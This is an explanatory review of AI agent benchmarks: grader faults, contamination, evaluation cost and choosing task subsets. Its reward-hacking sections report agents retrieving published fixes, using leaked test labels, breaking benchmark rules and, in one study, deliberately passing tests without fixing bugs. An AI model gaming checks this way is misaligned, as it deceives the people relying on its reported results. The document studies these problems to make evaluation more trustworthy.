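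MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component, such as the rule that updates a model during training. The agent can't change the rest of the code, and a limit on the model's size stops it from simply building a bigger one. Each task includes at least three strong methods designed by people, with their full code, and tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets.

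Lyu and colleagues convert every result to a scale on which the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Where a metric has a natural limit, such as 100% accuracy, reaching it scores 100. The formula for such a metric is

score = 100 × ((result − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

with γ chosen so that the best human method lands on 50. Suppose the worst human method is 60% accurate and the best is 90%. Then γ is about 2.4, and an agent that reaches 95% scores 72.

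The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so a method that works in only some of them scores low. Scores of 60, 60 and 5 give 26, while an ordinary average would give 42. The best human method averages less than 50 across the benchmark (42.6), because different methods are best in different settings.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models tested on the full set, averaging 28.1 on its first test run and 36.0 on its final submission, after at most three runs. It beat the human score in robotics and in optimisation. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown, and seldom explained why their occasional new ideas should work.

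In an extra experiment on five language-model training tasks, agents could choose how to divide their computing between many small trial runs and a few larger ones. Only GPT-5.4 improved with this freedom. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents were poor at planning experiments as well as at proposing methods.

### Improving a model by any method

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and asks it to train the model to score as high as possible on the test. The agent may use the internet, but has to find its own data and write its own training code. It does not need to come up with a new idea. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

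The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks each run, and a run that breaks these rules gets the untrained base model's score. The check flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs and found that Kimi K2.5 had once submitted a ready-made assistant model after its own training failed.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

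1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

where the official model is the finished assistant that the base model's developer released. On the tool-use test, the average official model scores 85.0 and the average base model 1.5, a gap of 83.5 points. On the science test the gap is only 27.7, so a point there counts three times as much.

In March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. The improvement over the base models is less impressive than it looks, because they often failed by giving answers in the wrong format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% mostly by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. Going much further would probably take harder techniques,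 such as learning from a stronger model.

Agents sometimes beat the official models on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on the tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent was preparing the model for only that test, while Google was building a general assistant.

Later agents have come much closer to the official models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives separate results for three of the four base models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, scores 4.5% untrained and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, raised its score to 36.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed a little over a third of the gap, but that figure is an average across all four base models, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

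## When the grader is wrong

A grading program can lower a score by rejecting correct work, usually because its tests require something the task didn't specify. It can also raise a score by accepting incorrect work because its tests check too little. A benchmark with both faults can still produce a plausible score, so readers can't detect the faults from the score alone.

One SWE-bench Verified task comes from Pylint, a program that looks for errors in Python code. A user opened an issue asking for Pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The merged fix included a new function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the tests import the function by name, so they crash on any solution without a function of that name. OpenAI, which published the example, also describes a SymPy task whose pull request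 fixed three issues. The agent sees only one of them, and often fixes it correctly but fails the tests for the other two.

The original test for one task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, is too lenient. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y, but the test only uses data in which both inputs have missing values. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch from an IBM agent that passed this test, although it stops with an error when only x has missing values.

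### How common the faults are

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. A further 5.1% had other problems.

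The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the full 500. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably include few whose tests reject most correct solutions, because o3 solved them reliably, but they could easily include some whose tests check too little.

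An earlier paper, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), estimated that a smaller share of the benchmark was faulty, 5% to 10%, depending partly on how strictly the reviewer judges. Brand and Denain examined 40 of 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid.

After OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true total could be higher. The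 Decoder describes one broken task in which the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

The engineers judged inadequate tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the pipeline did so in 4.1%. Inadequate tests are harder to notice than unfair ones because a wrong patch that passes looks like any other success.

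To find incorrect patches that the grader had accepted, Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests for tasks in SWE-bench Lite and Verified. They ran the new tests on the merged repairs and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were at fault. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests.

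They also found errors in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. For example, when a result ran over two lines, the program could record a comment as the name of a test. Together, the two problems had caused 345 wrong patches to be marked as correct, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Fixing the problems changed the rank of 40.9% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% on Verified, where the top two agents became tied.

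*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often wrong patches could pass the tests. Language models tried to pass the tests for 49 Verified tasks from two repositories without fixing the issues. Rajan counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the merged fix on any of the inputs tried. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8% when Rajan counted only inputs that the issue describes.

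These rates describe a deliberate attack. An agent that is trying to fix the bug should produce fewer wrong passes, but estimates of how many vary widely. Rajan cites an audit that refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing trials across five benchmarks. In Rajan's own check of 1,344 passing patches on DeepSWE, a language model judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong.

### What a repair does to the scores

Terminal-Bench offers the best evidence on how much these faults matter, because the same agents ran before and after a repair. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited version 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one:

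- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the verifier disagreed. In a task about optimising a database query, the verifier required the database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
- Twelve tasks had broken since release because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.
- Eight had problems with the sandbox, such as too little memory for even the reference solution to run reliably.

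The repaired tasks went into version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and scores rose by up to 12 points. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had passed each of these five in at most 15% of trials before the repair and in more than half afterwards. The old verifier had often rejected their valid solutions. Some other tasks became stricter, and their pass rates fell.

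The ranking barely changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order. No agent moved more than three places.

A faulty grader can make scores too low without changing how agents rank. Suppose it rejects every solution to 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and three agents would otherwise solve 80%, 70% and 60% of tasks of every kind. They score 72%, 63% and 54%, which leaves them in the correct order. The order changes only when a fault lowers some agents' scores more than others'. On Terminal-Bench, 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents that could solve hard tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the general trend and rose three places, while the two weakest agents fell further behind.

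A high correlation across 19 agents of widely varying ability is also weak evidence that a benchmark can correctly rank two agents of similar ability. Version 2.0 was therefore good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to choose between two similar ones. It was also unreliable for judging whether an agent had reached a fixed level of ability, which a company needs to know when a safety policy sets a threshold.

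*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. For this work, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that automated audits had flagged.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
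| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The changes affected 66% of the tasks, but those tasks had not necessarily been producing wrong grades. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, often just to stop irrelevant tests from running. When the team rewrote instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text. The edit went into the release only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

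On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of tasks, and the weakest of 11 agents resolved 87.2%. One of the audits had used failed runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, so the repairs may have favoured those two models slightly. Rajan sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 where a wrong patch still passed in a deliberate attack.

### Contamination

A model trained on a benchmark's solutions can pass even when the tests are unfair. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This was one of several signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

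To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's description, merged repair and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model had not been given. A judge model rated each reply, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer. All three models could reproduce the repair or the wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini once did so from only the task's identifier.

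This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores, because a model may have memorized a fix that it could have worked out anyway.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks from Verified with similar bug fixes from the same repositories that had never been part of SWE-bench. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the repository's name and the issue, and asked which files the repair had changed. Its three guesses included a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. The other bug fixes were also public, so the model may have seen them too.

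Another way to look for contamination is to compare old tasks with new ones. If exposure in training raises scores, agents should do better on older tasks, which have had longer to spread across the internet. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Coding Agents Have Converged*, 2026) found no detectable effect. The correlation between a repair's year and the share of the top ten agents that solved the task was −0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.148 to +0.012. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the agents' models could have seen old and new tasks alike. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, so even its newest tasks were public well before the leading agents appeared.

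*BenchChecker* (2026) reports a clearer effect. Removing the tasks it identified as contaminated lowered the scores of the top ten agents on Verified by up to a relative 11.8%, which would take a score of 70% to about 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, the largest relative drop was 55.9%. The drops were larger for harder tasks, where remembering the answer helps most. But scores on harder tasks would also fall if the removed tasks happened to be the easier ones in that group, so the drop doesn't measure memory alone.

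Some developers now adjust for contamination themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and leaves flagged tasks out of its headline scores. This makes the scores more credible, but they may not cover the same tasks as another company's scores.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways an answer can reach an agent. The model may have seen it in training, the agent may find it during the trial, or the scaffold or evaluation software may put it in the prompt by mistake. They confirmed leaks of the third kind in four of the nine benchmark setups they examined. The second and third kinds could help even a model trained before the benchmark existed.

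### Reward hacking

An agent that looks up the published repair passes without doing the work the benchmark is meant to test. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means passing the check while missing the task's intent. An honest but incomplete fix that passes weak tests earns the same score but is not reward hacking.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined the problem at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A language model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor blocked access to published fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It fell by much less than 63% because the model could solve many of these tasks unaided. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frontier model that had copied solutions on 351 tasks it passed. With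 access blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

Unlike the faults in Terminal-Bench, this problem can seriously distort comparisons, because some models do it far more than others. Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual include these four agents:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard setup | Access restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
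| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard setup but by only 6 with restricted access. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, is level with GPT-5.4 in the standard setup but almost 4 points behind with restricted access.

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), measured rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate depends on the model, on which hacks the tasks make possible, and, as Jain found, on how the prompt is worded.

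Machine-learning benchmarks have the same problem. *Praxist* (2026) compares its agent with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8 on the 75 competitions of MLE-bench. Five of the Claude Code results received no score after a screen for severe cheating.

### Leaked answers in MLE-bench

Some of MLE-bench's own files make cheating easy. Chan and colleagues list four competitions in which the material given to the agent reveals test answers:

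- Multi-modal Gesture Recognition, where the test files contain the labels
- Smartphone Decimeter 2022, where the leak makes a perfect score trivial
- HuBMAP Kidney Segmentation, where it makes a nearly perfect score trivial
- Random Acts of Pizza, where it allows perfect prediction, and which the maintainers say they should drop

An agent could use such a leak without intending to cheat. Machine-learning engineers routinely search their data for anything that predicts the answer, and a leaked label predicts it perfectly.

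The leaderboard has a "known leakage" column. For entries submitted after 24 April 2025, a tick means the developers reported that their agent used leaked test labels. An agent without a tick may also have used them, if its developers did not notice or did not report it.

Two entries, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), have ticks. The four competitions make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so removing every medal won in them would lower an entry's medal rate by at most 5.3 points. Disarray would still have at least 72.4%, well above the 61.3% of the best entries without a tick, but LoongFlow could fall below them, to 57.3%.

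Other known faults make competitions harder or just different. One chemistry competition leaves out structural data for the test molecules. In a speech competition, the test set has a much wider range of labels than it should, and the same speakers can appear in both training and test data. Several of the faulty competitions are in the smaller Lite set, where each one counts for more.

The maintainers plan to repair the faulty competitions in version 2 and ask developers to keep including them until then. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports repairs to four of them: the chemistry competition and all the leaking ones except Random Acts of Pizza. The repairs changed the files the agent receives but not the test answers. This makes the test fairer, but its conditions no longer match the leaderboard's.

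### What maintainers would merge

Even perfect tests check only what the code does. Maintainers also have to read the code and look after it for years, so they may turn down a patch that works. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing who or what had written them.

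The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the reviewers, so METR adjusts for it by dividing acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

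The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the issue or for breaking other code, problems that better tests might have caught. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as being unnecessarily long or not following the project's conventions. The share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality.

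METR also had the maintainers review patches that had failed the tests. Across 27 issues, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is far below the rate in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's maintainers also required more than working code, so they could have turned down working patches that the tests had wrongly rejected.

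The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting would resolve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is only weak evidence on whether the gap between benchmark scores and merge rates is growing. Across all five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release.

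## Why reduced task sets are used

A complete run of an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so evaluators often run only some of the tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks. That paid for one run of each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark they tried. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), four of the nine benchmarks were already reduced versions, and many combinations are still missing because of the expense.

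### What a run costs

For software engineering, the leaderboard uses SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared the cost of 33 runs on it. The median run cost $163 in model fees, and the most expensive cost $1,600. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. At the same prices per task, running all 500 Verified tasks once would cost $1,630 for the median agent and $16,000 for the most expensive. These figures exclude the discounts that model providers give on recently processed text, so the real bills were probably lower.

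A more expensive run doesn't necessarily score higher. On the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, a run that cost $1,600 resolved 54% of the tasks, while a run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 72% for $464. Gemini 2.0 Flash resolved 24% for less than $5.

On MLE-bench, evaluators pay for GPU time as well as model fees. Running three seeds takes up to 5,400 GPU-hours on the full benchmark and up to 1,584 on Lite (22 competitions × 24 hours × 3). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices the recommended GPU at $1.50 an hour, so the GPU time costs up to $8,100 for the full benchmark and up to about $2,400 for Lite.

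Model fees can double that cost. In one seed of the full benchmark, o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and wrote 15 million. Hugging Face estimates that the seed cost about $5,500 in total, so testing six such agents with three seeds each would cost around $100,000.

The full MLE-bench dataset is also 3.3 terabytes, and it took OpenAI two days to download and prepare. Lite's 22 competitions need only 158 gigabytes, 116 of which belong to one competition on detecting skin cancer.

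Grading with a language model also costs money. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a full evaluation on PaperBench's 20 papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, costs about $832, and that this limited how often the researchers could repeat it.

Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach any technical obstacle. If only the companies that build the models can afford to test them properly, outsiders can't check the companies' results. Repeating runs adds to the expense. Running every combination on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would have cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for running each once. By April 2026, its maintainers had paused testing of new models to work on reliability.

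### Three reasons for a smaller set

Using fewer tasks lowers the cost of an evaluation and gives developers quick feedback while they are still changing an agent. Evaluators also remove faulty tasks.

These aims call for different subsets. A subset meant to save money should resemble the whole benchmark, so that its score is a good estimate of the full score. Removing faulty tasks should change the score, because the old one was wrong. A development subset needs tasks on which an improvement would show up, so tasks that every version of the agent passes are useful only for spotting new mistakes. It should also be separate from the tasks used for the final score, or the developer may tune the agent to the test. SWE-bench Lite therefore comes with 23 extra tasks for development, and MLE-bench with seven extra competitions.

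| Subset | Size | Main reason | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 tasks | Cost and faster development | Filters for short, self-contained bug fixes, then a sample |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 2,294 tasks | Faulty tasks | Human review of 1,699 tasks, with priority for hard ones |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 of the 500 Verified tasks | Cost and storage | 25 tasks from each of two repositories, meant to match Verified's difficulty |
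| MLE-bench Lite | 22 of 75 competitions | Cost | All competitions rated low in complexity |

### SWE-bench Lite and Verified

SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 tasks sampled from SWE-bench after filtering. The filtering removed issues that had fewer than 40 words, contained images or links, or referred to other issues. It also removed tasks whose tests check error messages and tasks whose repair changed more than one file, created or deleted a file, or had more than three separate blocks of edits.

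Lite appears to be easier than the full SWE-bench, although the SWE-bench website describes it as preserving the original's range of difficulty. A repair confined to one file, as these rules require, is usually easier than one that spans several. Developers who reviewed tasks for OpenAI in 2024 estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with less than 10% of the tasks in Lite. In August 2024, the best leaderboard score was 43% on Lite and 20% on the full set.

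Verified is also easier than the original, but mostly because tasks with serious problems were screened out. Three developers labelled each of the 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of them reported a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI then kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour, and drew the rest at random to reach 500.

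GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase may come from a larger share of quick tasks, because fewer than 10% of Verified's tasks would take over an hour. But when OpenAI compared tasks with similar time estimates, the pass rate within each group was also higher on Verified. This suggests that removing impossible tasks helped raise the score, since a larger share of easy tasks alone would have left those rates unchanged, as they roughly were for Lite. The strict screening probably also discarded some good tasks that were difficult to describe, so the increase may not be due entirely to removing impossible ones.

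Scores on Lite and Verified come mostly from different tasks. *DARE* (2026) counts 207 Lite tasks that are not in Verified, which leaves 93 in both. A score of 40% on one and 50% on the other therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has improved.

A score labelled "SWE-bench Verified" may not cover all 500 of the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, for example because a test needs network access. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models. Suppose an agent passes 350 of 477 tasks, or 73.4%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 70.0% to 74.6%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would pass.

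### Verified Mini

Mini needs about 5 gigabytes of storage, compared with 130 for Verified. The task list in *SWE-Replay* (2026) has 25 tasks from Django and 25 from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Mini is described as a random subset on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page, but there is practically no chance that a random draw of 50 tasks would include only those two repositories. Verified has 231 Django tasks and 44 Sphinx tasks, so a random draw would typically include about 23 from Django, four from Sphinx and 23 from the other ten repositories.

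Using two repositories probably saves storage because tasks from the same project can share much of their software. *SWE-Replay* describes Mini as having approximately the same distribution of difficulty and performance as Verified. But Mini doesn't cover all the same kinds of work. Skill with scientific software such as SymPy doesn't raise an agent's score on Mini, and Sphinx tasks count for half the score, compared with 9% on Verified.

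The same 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks appear in research on agents that improve themselves. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) takes these 50 tasks from an earlier project of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and adds 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A small set is convenient for this work because each round of changes can produce another agent to test.

### Samples made for a single study

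Many researchers choose their own subset. Zhao and colleagues wanted to test 18 combinations of model and scaffold, which would have taken 9,000 trials on all of SWE-bench Verified. They used 100 tasks instead, which reduced the number of trials to 1,800. They balanced the repositories in the first random draws and matched the full benchmark's mix of repositories and difficulty levels in later ones.

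The resulting sample is close to Verified in difficulty, since 35% of its tasks should take less than 15 minutes, compared with 39% of the full set. The mix of repositories is less similar. Django's share falls from 46% to 33%, while the sample includes both of Verified's seaborn tasks and its only Flask task. All 18 agents attempted the same tasks, so comparisons among them are fair, but the best agent's 63% isn't a direct estimate of its score on Verified.

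*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses samples designed to show whether a scaffold change helps or hurts. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers ran four models on all 89 tasks, then picked 31, aiming for a balance of tasks the models usually passed, sometimes passed and usually failed. For SWE-bench Verified, they started with ten tasks from each of three difficulty levels. A third of these should take more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark.

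The researchers then adjusted the Verified sample, after seeing how the original scaffold performed, to include tasks with room for improvement. This makes changes easier to detect, but it can also create an apparent improvement. Some tasks will look difficult only because the original scaffold failed them by chance, and a new scaffold will tend to do better on them even if it is no better overall. Rerunning the original scaffold on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

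A quick sample can also be a first step towards a full run. *ContextWeaver* (2026) tested 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, then ran all 300 and reported the sample separately. On SWE-bench Pro, it used several groups of tasks, including all 237 in Python, the 51 hardest, and 30 that required large changes. Another paper could easily cite a score from any of these groups as a "SWE-bench Pro" result.

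AI companies also have their own reduced sets. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reports results on MLE-bench-30 and PaperBench-10, sets of 30 and 10 tasks. The MLE-bench leaderboard has no column for a 30-competition set, so OpenAI's MLE-bench-30 result can't be compared directly with the entries there.

### Saving money without dropping tasks

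An evaluator can also keep every task and run each one fewer times. In *Praxist*, each agent attempted all 75 MLE-bench competitions once, which takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. Running Lite with three seeds takes almost as many, at 1,584. For roughly the same budget, an evaluator can see either how an agent does on every competition or how much its results vary on the easiest ones. Some groups still measure both. *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, reports a medal rate of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs of the full set.

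Another option is to shorten the work in each task. PaperBench has a version called Code-Dev that grades an agent's code without running it. Hugging Face estimates that this halves the cost of running the agent, to about $4,000, and reduces the cost of grading from $66 per paper to $10. The score is weaker evidence of whether the agent can replicate a paper, because code that looks right may fail when run.

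### What MLE-bench Lite changes

Lite consists of the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench. Sixteen involve classifying images, classifying text or making predictions from tables. The hardest competitions in the full set include the Vesuvius Challenge, in which entrants look for ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

OpenAI's leaderboard gives separate medal rates for Lite, for the 38 competitions of medium complexity and for the 15 of high complexity. These six entries show how the results differ:

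| Agent | Hours per competition | Lite | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 24 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 12 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 62.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 68.2% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Leeroo, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 68.2% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
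| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |

All of these agents score higher on Lite than overall, but no fixed rule converts one score into the other. AIDE's medal rate on Lite is 2.1 times its overall rate, while MLEvolve's is 1.3 times. Lite contains 29% of the competitions and accounts for 61% of AIDE's medals but 38% of MLEvolve's, because newer agents win medals in far more of the harder competitions.

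Agents can also rank differently on Lite than on the full benchmark. R&D-Agent beats Famou-Agent by 6 points on Lite but loses by more than 8 on the full benchmark. On average per seed, R&D-Agent wins 15 medals on Lite and Famou-Agent wins 13.7. On the other 53 competitions, R&D-Agent wins 11.3 and Famou-Agent wins 19.

Time may explain part of this reversal, since Famou-Agent had 24 hours per competition and R&D-Agent had 12. PiEvolve, another agent on the leaderboard, has entries at both limits, and doubling its time raised its medal rate by 6 points on Lite and by 13 on the medium competitions. But time can't fully explain such differences. MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 and Leeroo both had 24 hours and have the same score on Lite, so a developer who saw only the Lite results would have had no reason to prefer Leeroo, even though it is almost 7 points ahead overall.

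Lite also has a higher share of competitions with known problems. The maintainers list five of its 22 (23%), compared with 11 of all 75 (15%). Three of the five have crowded human leaderboards, where a tiny difference in accuracy can decide whether an agent wins a medal. These three make up 14% of a Lite score but 4% of a full one. Leaked answers are a slightly smaller problem on Lite, which contains one of the four leaking competitions, Random Acts of Pizza. It can add at most 4.5 percentage points to an agent's medal rate on Lite, compared with 5.3 for all four on the full benchmark.

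Despite these drawbacks, Lite lets groups use the benchmark when they cannot afford to run all 75 competitions. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) ran an ensemble of five small open models on all 22 Lite competitions without a GPU. Model fees were about $1.34 per competition, or roughly $30 for the whole set.

A group that has run only Lite can also compare its result with 26 listed Lite scores, because OpenAI asks everyone who submits a full run to report the Lite score separately. A close comparison also requires similar hardware and time limits. OpenAI suggests that Lite users may reduce both to save more money, but warns that this can make an agent perform worse. *Diversity over Scale* prints the official Lite scores for context but describes them as not comparable with its own, because those agents used frontier models and had 12 to 24 hours per competition.

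## How to choose a subset that keeps the ranking

A subset of tasks can predict either an agent's score on the full benchmark or how several agents would rank on it. The ranking is easier to predict, and the best tasks for predicting one may be a poor choice for predicting the other.

### Predicting scores and predicting order

Selection usually starts from a table of past results, with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each entry is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or the share of trials passed if the agent had several. With m tasks, and X_ij as agent i's result on task j, the agent's full score is the mean of its row:

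y_i = (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im) / m

The task is to pick k of the m columns so that results on those k tasks predict either the score y_i or the order of the agents. A plain average over the k tasks is enough to predict the order. Ndzomga's study of agent benchmarks predicts the score with a regression, a formula that gives each chosen task a weight. It fits the weights using agents that have already run the full benchmark.

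The usual measure of success for scores is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true scores from their average)

A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average score for every agent gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ measure how well the predicted order of agents matches the true order. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true ranks. Without ties, Kendall's τ is the share of agent pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

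In this invented example, two subsets each predict the full scores of four agents:

| | Full score | Subset 1 predicts | Subset 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| Agent B | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| Agent C | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Agent D | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| R² | | −2.2 | 0.71 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Subset 1 scores every agent 20 points too low but ranks them all correctly. Subset 2's scores are off by at most 6 points, but it puts the wrong agent first. The first subset is better for choosing between these agents, and the second is better for checking whether an agent has passed a fixed threshold.

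### Why tasks of middling difficulty tell most

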